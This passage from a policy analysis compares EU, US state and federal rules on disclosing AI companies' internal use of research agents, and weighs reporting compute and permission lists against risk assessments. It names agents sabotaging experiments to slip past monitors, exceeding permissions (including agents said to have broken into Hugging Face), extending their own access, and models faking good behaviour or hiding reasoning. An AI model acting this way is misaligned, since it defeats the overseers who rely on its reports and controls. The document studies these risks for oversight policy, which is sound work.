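The Model Report is due when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper say that for a model used only inside the company, regulators mainly receive the developer's Safety and Security Framework, a high-level description of its processes. Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, according to Delaney and colleagues. During a period like that, the AI Office could have the company's general framework but not the detailed Model Report.

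The Code does mention compute used after training. Kwon and Casper report that Measure 1.2 ties new evaluations to changes in training compute, inference compute or the tools and access that a model has. Measure 7.6 requires an updated Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has access to more tools or uses more inference compute. A developer that let its agents launch training jobs might therefore have to update its report. It is less clear that doubling the number of agents would require an update, because the measure is about what the model can do. A thousand copies of an agent can do far more together than one can, but running more copies doesn't change the capabilities of each.

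### Compute figures in EU documents

The AI Act requires providers to record a model's training compute, training time and energy consumption, and to give this information to the AI Office on request. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ operations, even if training is still under way.

The training compute figure could include some of the agents' work. Under Recital 111, training compute includes the operations used to generate synthetic data and to fine-tune the model before deployment. If internal agents spent a month writing training examples for the next model, the compute they used should be part of that model's total. But the provider reports one sum, so a reader could not tell how much of it came from agents. The compute that agents used to review code or plan experiments would not obviously count.

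The Code's documentation form also asks how much compute a benchmark inference task requires, such as generating a set number of tokens on stated hardware. The AI Office could use this figure to estimate the total inference compute of a company's agents if it also knew how many tokens they processed, but the form does not ask for that number.

### Federal compute reporting, 2023–2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, shows what compulsory compute reporting might look like. It directed the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

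Companies developing the most powerful models had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of safety tests. Until Commerce set its own definition, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The initial threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second, or the capacity of about 100,000 H200 chips at the rating given earlier.

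In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make this reporting routine. Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations or any large computing cluster that they had or planned within six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. It could have asked about the subjects in the order and other matters related to the models' safety and reliability, which might have included internal agents.

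President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalised the rule. The precedent suggests that a government can define compute reporting precisely enough for a regulation and can require it before a company releases a model. But the reports would have shown only the size of a company's cluster and its largest training runs, not how the company divided its chips between uses. A company that moved half its cluster from serving customers to running internal agents would have reported the same total computing power before and after. Experiments run by agents would have appeared only if a single training run exceeded the threshold.

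### Other state and federal measures

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar to California's law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that SB 315 adds independent audits of safety compliance; these are annual and begin in 2028. An auditor who checks only compliance would have no reason to examine agents' compute or permissions unless the law or the developer's own framework included a commitment about them.

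Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with who checks AI systems. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Neither bill, in its 2025 version, would have required regular reports on internal agents.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls. The accord also provides for an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company could apply those controls to its internal agents, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

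In Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require more disclosure than any of the state laws. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. The bill's main sanction is to ban developers that do not comply from deploying their systems, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill cannot be enforced against a system that never leaves the developer. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

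Federal law could also weaken the state rules. New York's act lets DIGIT accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of the state's incident-reporting rule, but not in place of the internal-use summaries. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI regulation cannot by itself repeal the requirement for those summaries. That would take an act of Congress or a successful court challenge.

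### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper found three gaps in how the EU rules, the California and New York laws and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill treat internal deployment: unclear scope, assessments that cannot keep up with changing systems, and regulators' lack of information.

The two state laws do best on scope because they explicitly mention internal use, although they leave the word "extensively" undefined. Whether the EU's rules cover internal systems depends on how Recital 97 is read. The federal bill covers internal systems but could not be used to penalise their owners. Executive Order 14110 largely avoided the problem because its duties depended on training models and owning chips, whether or not anyone outside the company could use the models.

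Kwon and Casper suggest that a law could instead apply to systems that do certain things, such as working with sensitive infrastructure, or to systems whose cumulative inference compute passes a limit. They think a compute limit would be harder to evade but might not track risk well. Under a compute limit, developers would also have to measure their internal inference to know whether the law applied to them.

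All these rules have trouble with systems that change gradually. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and alters every day through February. By March it may be substantially different, although no single change was large enough to require disclosure. Similarly, a developer that gave its agents 5% more compute each week would increase the total by almost 90% over a quarter. Under the state laws, this would appear in the next quarterly summary if the developer had assessed the risk and chose to mention the increase. The EU Code handles this better because changes in tools and inference compute can prompt an update between scheduled reports. But the provider judges whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety case, and could decide that each weekly increase had not.

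The lack of information is harder to fix by changing a definition. A regulator that can demand documents still has to know what to ask for, and it has little information about a system used only inside a company. New York's register lists the companies DIGIT can ask, but not the systems they run. Regulators could get much more detail under the federal bill or the EU's powers to request documents once they had a reason to use them. Reports on computing clusters would have shown the government which companies had enough chips to run agents on a large scale, whether or not they had launched a product, but it would still have had to ask what the chips were used for.

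The table compares the filings that these rules require or would have required.

| Rule | What it asks about internal use | Is compute named? | Who receives it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Only in the training threshold | Cal OES | Every three months, or on the developer's schedule |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Only in the training threshold | DIGIT | Every three months, or on a schedule DIGIT accepts |
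| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Nothing specific | Yes, training compute | European AI Office | On request |
| EU Code of Practice, Model Report (signatories only) | How the model is used to develop, oversee or evaluate other models | An increase in inference compute can prompt an update | European AI Office | At release and after material changes |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed | Nothing specific, but the regulator can request code, data and weights | No figure for internal use | Department of Energy | On request |
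| Executive Order 14110, revoked | Nothing specific | Yes, the computing power of large clusters | Commerce Department | On an ongoing basis |
| Commerce reporting rule, never finalised | Nothing specific, but follow-up questions could have covered it | Yes, thresholds for training runs and clusters | Commerce Department | Every quarter |

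## The case for reporting compute amounts and permissions

One argument for making developers report their agents' compute and permissions is that outsiders could otherwise miss a large increase in research capacity. Outsiders can follow some of a company's hiring through LinkedIn, but a company can get more work from agents by running more copies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that automated researchers could work in parallel and around the clock as long as there is compute to run them. A workforce of agents could therefore double in a quarter without any new hires, and the clearest evidence would be in the developer's own compute records.

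In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on this kind of automation for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), says participants disagreed about whether AI progress would accelerate sharply or level off as agents did more of the research. They broadly agreed that a runaway acceleration was possible, and that it could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside the company. The report therefore calls for better indicators of how far automation has gone. Outsiders currently depend on what companies choose to release, and Toner and colleagues think SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice have done little to change that.

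### Why supporters want figures

Supporters say reporting would take little extra work because developers already hold most of the data. Chan and colleagues expect frontier companies to track compute meticulously to control costs and plan infrastructure. Pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of making a model, takes months of planning and needs reserved hardware, so someone at the company has to know how its chips are being used. This is an inference about how these companies work, but it is hard to doubt because chips are among their largest expenses. It is less certain that they record whether a person or an agent launched each job.

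The figures could also give an early sign of automated research. If a company's internal inference grows much faster than its compute for customers, its own agents are probably doing more of the work, whereas if the two grow together, the company may just be getting bigger. Delaney and colleagues, in their guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe detailed reporting on automated research as a leading indicator of accelerating capabilities. Chan and colleagues call many of their metrics lagging indicators, because they measure automation that has already happened. Both descriptions can be right, because a shift in compute comes after a change in how a company works but may come before the more capable models that result.

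Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Letting an agent start large training runs increases the need for oversight. A list of the agent's permissions would show where the company has stopped requiring a person's decision, and so how much it relies on its monitoring and on the agent behaving well.

### Distribution of compute usage

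Of the 14 metrics Chan and colleagues propose, the distribution of compute usage is the closest to a plain report of compute amounts. A developer would report the FLOP used for each stage of training (pre-training, mid-training and post-training), evaluation, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. Internal inference includes running the coding and research agents.

Most of the effort would go into sorting jobs and logs. The paper suggests one program to label jobs as they reach the computing cluster and another to label the logs of internal agents and chats. With these programs, a developer could produce the figures quarterly or weekly. Chan and colleagues rate the metric's feasibility as moderate to high.

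But the proposed metric divides compute by activity and does not record who started each activity. A test training run counts as an experiment whether a researcher or an agent launched it, so the internal inference category leaves out the jobs that agents launch. The metric also doesn't cover the compute grant.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for this metric, possibly as totals for the whole industry, because competitors could learn a lot from one company's figures. Industry totals would protect the companies but make a large increase at one of them harder to detect. Suppose five developers each give their agents 22 units of compute, and one then doubles that amount. The industry total rises from 110 to 132, or 20%, which could just as easily result from ordinary growth at all five.

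### Capital share of research spending

The second metric compares spending on compute with all spending on AI research and development:

Capital share = (compute costs for R&D activities ÷ total R&D expenditure, including labour, compute and other costs) × 100

If agents take over work that people used to do, the percentage of research spending that goes to compute rather than salaries should rise. Chan and colleagues rate this metric as highly feasible. Companies already record research spending for budgets and taxes, and the standard definition of research in tax law could make their figures comparable. The metric is also less sensitive than a breakdown of compute, since competitors could learn little about methods or models from a single percentage.

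A regulator can also learn little about agents from capital share, because it would rise too if the company paid for a bigger training run, chips became more expensive or staff wasted compute. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reading capital share alongside the distribution of compute to separate inference spending from training spending, but neither metric distinguishes experiments run by agents from those run by researchers.

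### Permission lists

The permission list is the last of the 14 metrics. Chan and colleagues suggest including actions such as modifying production code, starting training runs, deploying models, and getting access to sensitive systems or data. For each action, the developer would give the default rule, such as "no review needed", and any significant exceptions.

A company that runs agents already has to decide how much compute and which permissions to give them, so the extra work is collecting those decisions from different teams and keeping the list up to date. The list could be short. One high-level entry the paper gives as an example is that AI systems can commit code to any repository on their own. An outsider would learn a good deal from that entry, and it wouldn't expose a particular weakness.

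Delaney and colleagues ask for similar information as part of a risk report. The report would cover whether models can run commands or change code and with what privileges, how much model-written code enters production without human review, and whether a model can extend its own access. The last item is especially useful because an agent that can do so could make the other answers out of date.

Permission lists could also supply the missing figure for compute grants. An entry such as "may start training runs" covers anything from a ten-minute test to a month on thousands of chips. Changing it to "may start training runs of up to 500 GPU-hours without approval, to a total of 20,000 a month" would add a compute limit to the permission. Chan and colleagues do not ask for such limits. They say companies should track permission lists internally, but do not include the lists in the metrics they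 suggest reporting confidentially to governments. The argument that outsiders should see the lists therefore rests more on Delaney and colleagues' guide.

### Narrower compute questions

Charnock and colleagues include one compute question in their table of suggested disclosures, which covers capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They ask how a developer divides its internal inference between internally deployed models and other models. The developer would report the average for the month before publication, in FLOP, GPU-hours or tokens. They ask this partly because extra inference compute can make a model much more capable than its training compute would suggest.

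The question needs to be clearer. Charnock and colleagues' definition lets a public model count as internally deployed, but their explanation of the question contrasts internally deployed models with public ones. Claude Opus 4.8 was both when it ran Anthropic's deception study. A company that did all its research with a public model could answer 100% under the definition and 0% under the explanation. The definition also classifies models rather than tasks, so if the company's lawyers used the same model to summarise contracts, their use would count too.

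A one-month average also leaves two months of each quarter unreported. Suppose internally deployed models take 80% of internal inference in January and February and 20% in March, and total internal inference is the same each month. A report published at the start of April would give 20%, although the average for the quarter was 60%.

Charnock and colleagues would put four other disclosures first: the behaviours that a developer monitors and its planned responses, differences in capability between internal and public models, safety mitigations, and human review of changes to the training pipeline. They chose disclosures that offer large benefits at little burden or risk to companies, so leaving this question out doesn't show that they think compute is uninformative.

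Two items in Delaney and colleagues' guide come closer to measuring what agents do. The first is the ratio of compute used on experiments that people designed and coded to compute used on experiments that AI models designed and coded. Toner and colleagues suggest almost the same ratio, and say it could show how far a company's leaders trust the agents' judgement about which experiments are worth running. Compute is scarce even at large developers, so letting agents choose how to use it is better evidence of trust than a press release.

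The second item compares inference spending on models used for AI research with the salaries of human researchers. It is more specific than capital share because a larger pre-training run would not affect it. However, it leaves out the experiments that agents launch, and it would fall if inference became cheaper, even if the agents did the same work.

Delaney and colleagues place compute amounts and permissions in the section of a risk report on model capabilities. They argue that public benchmarks may not show how capable a model is inside the codebase and infrastructure it can access. They want the figures as evidence for a safety case, so asking for amounts does not imply that amounts are enough.

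### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has 100 units of compute in each of two quarters. For simplicity, "experiments" means all research jobs except pre-training, and the developer uses all its internal inference to run agents.

| Use of compute | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 | 20 |
| Experiments launched by people | 18 | 6 |
| Experiments launched by agents | 12 | 24 |
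| Internal inference | 10 | 20 |
| Serving customers | 40 | 30 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** |
| **Agents' total (their experiments plus internal inference)** | **22** | **44** |

The compute that agents use or direct doubles, from 22 units to 44. Their share of the experiments rises from 40% to 80%, while the number of experiments that people launch falls by two-thirds. Agents' share of the compute that does not go to customers rises from 37% in the first quarter to 63% in the second.

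A report by activity alone would combine the two lines for experiments, which total 30 units in both quarters. Readers would see internal inference rise from 10 units to 20 and customer use fall from 40 to 30, but not that agents now launch most of the experiments. The report would also miss more than half of the 44 units of compute that agents control, because 24 of them go to experiments.

Capital share is a worse measure because it counts all research compute together. Suppose each unit costs $10 million, and each quarter the developer spends $300 million on researchers' salaries and $100 million on other research costs. In the first quarter, the 60 units used for research cost $600 million out of a total of $1 billion, for a capital share of 60%. In the second, 70 units cost $700 million out of $1.1 billion, or about 64%. The share would be the same if the agents had gained nothing and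 the developer had put the ten extra units into pre-training.

Delaney and colleagues' items reflect the change much better. The ratio of human to agent experiments falls from 18:12 to 6:24, assuming agents also design the experiments they launch. Inference spending rises from one-third to two-thirds of researchers' salaries.

The answer to Charnock and colleagues' question might not show growth in internal inference. If internally deployed models handle 8 of the 10 units of internal inference in the first quarter and 16 of the 20 in the second, the answer is 80% both times, even though their inference doubled.

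### Problems with measurement

The simplest objection is that companies would categorize their compute differently. If an agent runs a safety test on a new model, one company might call it evaluation and another internal inference. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, is even harder to categorize, because the model does a lot of inference during its own training. Chan and colleagues warn that comparing or adding up companies' figures could mislead without a common method. This is a strong objection to ranking developers, but a weaker one to comparing a single developer's reports over time, as long as that developer keeps its categories the same.

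Efficiency gains can hide growth in the agents' work. If engineers halve the compute needed for each token, the example's rise from 10 to 20 units of internal inference would mean four times as many tokens. If internal inference had stayed at 10 units, the agents could have read and written twice as much with no change in the reported figure. A developer could also report tokens, though a better model may need fewer of them to do a task. Chan and colleagues separately propose tracking how much less compute is needed each year to reach the same performance, which would help readers adjust the figures. These additions would not measure the agents' work exactly, but they would keep readers from assuming that the work hasn't changed because the compute figure hasn't.

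Market conditions also affect how a developer divides its compute. In the example, customers' use falls from 40 units to 30. Perhaps a competitor has released a better product and the developer has found another use for the idle chips. Even if internal inference had stayed at 10 units, the ratio of internal to external inference would have risen from 0.25 to 0.33 because of the fall in customers' use. Chan and colleagues accept that this ratio could depend heavily on demand and on what investors want.

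A reader who wants to measure automation needs to know why the balance changed. The agents' share of experiments would help, because customer demand does not affect it directly. The cause matters much less for judging what the agents could do, since an agent with access to ten spare units can use them whether the company planned to automate its research or lost some customers.

Shares reveal less to competitors than absolute amounts do, but they don't show how much compute is used. If the invented company's total compute had doubled between the quarters and the percentages had stayed as they are in the table, the agents' compute would have quadrupled, from 22 units to 88. A reader who saw only the percentages would think it had doubled. Charnock and colleagues suggest normalised figures for the public. A developer could, for example, set the first quarter at 100 and report later quarters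 relative to it. The agents' figure would then rise to 400, which would disclose the growth without the absolute amount.

Many jobs can't be clearly attributed to either a person or an agent. A researcher might propose an experiment, have an agent write the code, start the first run herself and leave the agent to launch 39 variations overnight. The company could attribute all 40 runs to the researcher because she had the idea, or attribute 39 of them to the agent because it submitted them. Delaney and colleagues' wording, "designed and coded", doesn't determine which count to use, because the researcher designed the experiment and the agent coded it.

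Submission is the easiest of these to record, as long as agents have their own accounts. If they work through their users' accounts, the cluster's records will list the user. Companies may need labels that follow work from one stage to the next. Chan and colleagues mention a proposal by Cursor, which makes a programming tool, for a standard way to label AI-generated code, and a company could label compute jobs similarly. Counting by submission would exaggerate the agents' intellectual contribution when people design the work, but it would correctly record who was using the chips, which matters more for oversight.

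Written permissions may differ from practice. Managers may grant exceptions freely, or an engineer may approve forty requests in a row without reading them. Chan and colleagues raise this problem themselves. A list of permissions also can't show what agents do when they exceed them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

A developer could answer the first of these doubts by reporting both its rules and how it applied them. Charnock and colleagues' fourth priority, the proportion of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, does this for one important kind of action. For another of Chan and colleagues' metrics, a developer would randomly sample AI-generated work and record what review each item had received, what defects it contained, and when people found them. If reviewers approved nearly everything and the defects surfaced later in production, the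 approval requirement would be worth little. Such sampling takes much more effort than writing a list, and Chan and colleagues rate its feasibility as only low to moderate.

Permission lists don't measure an agent's reliability either. A company might reasonably let a dependable agent do more with less review, so a longer list doesn't always mean more danger. The list still shows how much would depend on the company being right that the agent is dependable.

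People could still disagree about what accurate figures meant. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants who expected an acceleration and those who expected a plateau could each explain away contrary evidence. The first group might read the doubling in the example as the start of rapid progress, while the second might say that agents had taken over the easy experiments and would soon reach work they could not do. Chan and colleagues add that one remaining human task, such as setting research direction, could hold back progress even after agents had automated nearly everything else. Automating that last task might speed up research dramatically while barely changing the compute figures.

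This weakens the claim that compute amounts can forecast the pace of AI progress, but has much less bearing on the claim that they show how much of a company's research is done by agents. Toner and colleagues seem lukewarm about spending data. They mark some indicators on their list as especially feasible to collect and some as especially valuable, but give neither mark to the distribution of research spending. They do mark the size and sophistication of the tasks that companies delegate to AI as especially valuable. However, their spending category covers staff, data collection and tools as well as compute, so they were not rating a breakdown of agents' compute specifically.

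### What a workable definition needs

Accounting rules for training compute offer some guidance. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) sets out seven principles for laws that apply to models above a certain training cost or amount of compute. The paper is not about internal agents, and some of its principles transfer to them better than others.

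The most useful measure of compute counts everything the developer uses for a project, including failed attempts and supporting work. Casper and colleagues illustrate the danger of a narrow count with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model from which V3 had learned. A developer could likewise make its agents look cheap by reporting the cost of their inference but not of the training jobs they launch. The figure of $4 an hour for Anthropic's deception agents would be misleading in this way if reported alone. A full count would also include jobs that crashed, methods that the agents abandoned, work by other agents that they started, and compute rented from outside companies.

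Casper and colleagues would exempt work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, so that a developer does not cross a regulatory threshold by running more safety tests. This exemption would be a problem in a report on agents because it might leave out the whole deception study and the monitor used to decide which methods could go ahead. Safety research can also involve broad permissions and large training jobs. Since a report need not trigger any extra duties, it could list safety work on a separate line and include it in the total.

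They would also leave out the compute used to make resources that anyone can download for free. For internal agents, that would mean leaving out the compute someone else used to train an open model, but counting the compute the developer uses to run it. Otherwise a company could remove its agents from the report by switching them to an open model.

Developers should be allowed to report reasonable estimates. If an agent calls another company's model, the developer may know the bill but not the number of operations, which it could estimate from the price of compute. Casper and colleagues compare this to accountants' estimates of asset values. They would also require developers to produce an itemised report that an auditor could check, with a justification for each estimate and exemption.

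They also want laws to set separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a developer can keep one low while the other rises. The same reasoning supports reporting agents' compute in both dollars and a physical unit such as GPU-hours. If the price of chip time halved, the same budget would buy twice as many GPU-hours, but the dollar figure would stay the same.

The remaining principle is to revise the standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months. Toner and colleagues worry that strict disclosure laws could lock in requirements that soon become outdated, and might give company lawyers more say over what engineers now tell officials informally. New York's regulator may be able to revise its requirements without a new statute, which would help keep them current. But frequent revision makes a company's reports harder to compare over time, so a developer that adopted new categories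 would need to recalculate the previous quarter's figures using them.

A developer could define its agents' compute for a quarter as the compute used for inference by every AI system doing multi-step work inside the company, plus the compute used by every job such a system submits, even if a person had the idea for the job. The developer would report the amount of compute granted next to the amount used, and separate the jobs a person had approved from those no person had.

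That division would connect the amounts to the permission list. Suppose that in the first quarter of the example, agents used 12 units for experiments, and people approved the jobs that used 10 of them. In the second quarter, after the rules changed, agents used 24 units for experiments, and people approved the jobs that used only 4 of them. The agents' total compute has doubled, but the amount used for experiments that no person approved has risen tenfold, from 2 units to 20.

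## The case for reporting risk assessments instead of amounts

A tenfold rise in the experiments that agents run without human approval could be alarming or routine, depending on what the experiments could damage and whether the company would notice. On this view, a regulator needs the developer's reasoning about danger more than its compute figures. The expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 leaned toward this position. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the group's argument that seeing a developer's safety cases helps outsiders understand how the developer justifies its decisions. The group drew a comparison with tobacco companies, which hid their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer rather than how many cigarettes they sold.

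Few people want developers to report risk assessments without any amounts. Even Delaney and colleagues, whose guide explains how to write such an assessment, want some compute figures as evidence in an argument about safety.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues ask for a safety case, an argument that using a system inside the company is acceptably safe. It addresses two threats separately: a model that does harm on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor who misuses, steals or tampers with a model. For each threat, the developer assesses whether the model or person could do the harm without anyone noticing (means), is inclined to do it (motive), and would have a chance to do it despite the company's controls (opportunity). Delaney and colleagues take these three questions from a forthcoming METR risk model.

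Evidence about a model's means includes its benchmark scores, the share of real engineering tasks it can do in the company's own code, its skill at hacking or persuasion, and how much of its reasoning people can read. Monitors often rely on the text in which a model works through a problem, and training that scores this text can teach the model to make it look harmless. Anthropic accidentally scored this text in training at least twice, affecting Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and was unsure how much the Mythos incident had changed the model's reasoning. Such an accident could matter more than a doubling of compute, but reporting GPU-hours would not reveal it.

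A model's motives are harder to test. A developer can stage a situation in which the model seems to have an unmonitored chance to act against the company, examine the model's internal workings for signs of deception, and record any misbehaviour in ordinary use, including minor incidents. If a competitor's model has misbehaved badly, the developer should explain why its own model would not do the same. None of this is conclusive, because models sometimes fake good behaviour.

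A model's opportunity to cause harm depends on its permissions and on the company's monitoring and security. The best evidence comes from attacking those controls. The developer can instruct a model to get past them, or train one to attempt sabotage, and report how often it succeeds. To assess the risk from insiders, the developer would report how it vets staff, how many people have each level of access, and whether the internal model would help someone build a weapon more than public models do.

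Compute is relevant to both means and opportunity. Spending on experiments that models design counts as evidence of means, because it suggests how capable the models are. Under opportunity, the developer describes any role AI plays in approving training runs or allocating compute. That role deserves close attention, since an agent that helps allocate the company's compute could influence its own share.

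Delaney and colleagues expect that, as models improve, the first safety cases to fail will be those that rely on agents lacking the means to cause harm. Controls can also fail in unforeseen ways, and the researchers think motive will probably matter most in the long run. A company at that stage is trusting its agents, and their compute and permissions give a rough idea of how much harm they could do if that trust is misplaced.

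The developer has to argue that its internal use adds little to the risk from publicly available AI systems and other tools, not that there is no risk. One weakness of this standard is that a company would find this easier to argue if it had released a more dangerous model. A fair comparison also has to include permissions, because the public can use Claude Opus 4.8 but can't use it to start training runs on Anthropic's cluster.

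### The same grant at two companies

Suppose two companies each grant their agents 20,000 GPU-hours a month for experiments. At each company, the agents use the full amount on 1,000 jobs of 20 GPU-hours each, and no person approves the individual jobs.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents can change | Small test models on a separate cluster | Training code and data for the next frontier model |
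| Whether agents can extend their own access | No | Yes |
| Planted sabotage that the monitor caught in tests | 90% | 30% |
| What happens to the results | A researcher repeats any result before the company relies on it | Changes go into the training pipeline automatically |

A rough estimate of the danger multiplies three numbers:

Undetected sabotaged jobs = jobs × share that agents sabotage × share of sabotage that the monitor misses

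Suppose each company's agents run 1,000 jobs a month and sabotage 1% of them. The first company's monitor misses 10% of the sabotaged jobs, or one a month, and the second's misses 70%, or seven a month. The missed job at the first company can spoil a test model, but a researcher will probably find the problem when repeating the result. The missed jobs at the second could affect its next product. A regulator could reasonably accept the first arrangement and object to the second, but a report of GPU-hours would make them look identical.

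The 1% is arbitrary. Nobody can measure that share well, particularly if models behave better in tests than in real use. The monitor could also do worse than its test score if agents choose the kinds of sabotage it is likely to miss.

The same formula shows why the amount still matters. If the first company raises its grant to 200,000 GPU-hours and its agents run 10,000 jobs, ten sabotaged jobs a month get past the monitor. The controls are as good as before, but there are ten times as many sabotaged jobs to catch. The example therefore supports asking for an assessment more strongly than it supports leaving out the amount.

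### Secrecy and racing

The other argument against publishing amounts is that they could help competitors. Chan and colleagues rate the commercial sensitivity of a company's compute distribution as high because it reveals the company's resources relative to its rivals and how productive its research is. They note that many frontier developers stopped disclosing pre-training compute in 2024. They rate the sensitivity of capital share, the proportion of research spending that goes to compute, as moderate because it exposes no techniques or capabilities. Charnock and colleagues worry more specifically that a change in how a company divides its compute could reveal a new pre-training run to competitors long before the model's release.

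But risk assessments contain secrets too. Chan and colleagues also give a high rating to information about how AI contributes to major decisions, such as whether to launch a training run. They rate records of AI systems subverting research, and of defects in AI-generated work, moderate to high. Charnock and colleagues warn that describing a safeguard in detail could show attackers, or a misaligned model, how to evade it. So secrecy is a reason to be careful about publishing either kind of report, but little reason to prefer one to the other.

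Publishing assessments carries a further risk. Charnock and colleagues, citing METR, say that pressure to disclose could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely, in case they find something embarrassing. For example, a company can avoid discovering that its monitor is weak by not testing it. Publishing amounts mostly avoids this risk, because a company pays for the chips its agents use and so already knows roughly how many there are.

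The fear that rivals would respond by speeding up their own research is harder to assess. Charnock and colleagues give no example of this and conclude that the risk is minimal. Companies already publish claims that seem at least as provocative. Anthropic has reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. A regularly reported compute figure might still have more effect than these claims because rivals would be more inclined to believe it.

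### Charnock and colleagues' four priorities

Charnock and colleagues justify each of the four disclosures that they would put ahead of compute share:

- **Behaviours the company monitors, and its planned responses.** Signatories to the EU Code of Practice must already report serious incidents, so the researchers think telling American regulators would cost little extra. The match is loose, since an incident report describes something that has gone wrong and this disclosure describes what the company watches for.
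- **Differences in capability between internal and public models.** Anthropic's policy already promises risk reports on internal models that may be riskier than its public ones, and OpenAI's safety framework covers internal agents that are substantially more capable than earlier systems.
- **Safety mitigations.** OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents, and Anthropic has committed to central logs that bring concerning behaviour to light.
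- **The proportion of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how.** Errors or sabotage that nobody catches could carry over into later models. The researchers say this might belong in a private report if it also covered the defects that reviewers found.

The first three justifications rest mainly on what developers already do or have to do. This makes the list practical, but it also favours familiar disclosures over ones that would give outsiders new information.

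The researchers don't explain why they left out compute share, but their discussion of its risks suggests a reason. They link it more directly than any other disclosure to both research strategy and racing. They do explain some other choices. For example, they considered asking for the number of internal deployments active at one time, but thought it more important to know what the models do, how autonomous they are and how the company monitors them.

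### Industry's objections

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal was the closest the United States has come to routine compute reporting, so the responses to it are a good guide to what companies would say about reporting agents' compute. Two business groups were willing to accept some reporting, but less often than quarterly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected that the department had not adequately justified quarterly reports, raised concerns about the burden and recommended annual reports instead. The Computer & Communications Industry Association supported the department's safety aims in its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), but asked for reports once or twice a year, with safeguards.

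Opponents of SB 1047 made a stronger argument about measurement in a coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024). They wrote that the cost of a training run is not always straightforward to determine. If a company's legal duties depend on that figure, they argued, officials will have a reason to investigate its finances and other records, which creates another burden and an adversarial relationship. The argument applies with some force to agents' compute, which is harder to define than the cost of one training run. It is weaker if the company's only duty is to report the figure, though someone would still have to check disputed figures.

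Fixed measures can also go out of date. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the proposal's computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which backed SB 53, accepts part of this objection. It agrees that as training becomes more efficient, developers may need less compute to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. This is a problem for a threshold that decides who must report. A compute figure without a threshold would need adjusting for efficiency, but it wouldn't exempt anyone from reporting.

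The tests used in risk assessments can become outdated even faster. According to Chan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the scale on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, so those evaluations can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. A developer that writes its own assessment can replace an outdated test without waiting for legislators, which is one of the best arguments for the approach.

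Many of the same trade groups opposed SB 53, at least in part. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill in July 2025, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups wanted amendments. The committee listed much the same positions in September, after legislators made the internal-use assessments confidential, but warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the changes. The list therefore doesn't show whether confidentiality satisfied them.

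In response to the complaint about burden, Encode (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, argued that only companies spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on training would meet the training threshold, so smaller ones would have no extra work. This addresses the effect on start-ups but doesn't show that frequent reports are worth the effort for large companies.

The industry's argument about burden favours reporting amounts over risk assessments. A company can calculate its capital share from accounts it already keeps, whereas a full safety case may require weeks of attacks on its own controls and controlled trials with human participants. Delaney and colleagues reduce the work by letting developers reuse recent tests and write shorter reports when little has changed. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the burden of their disclosures to come from setting up the process, but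 they did not estimate its size.

### One federal standard

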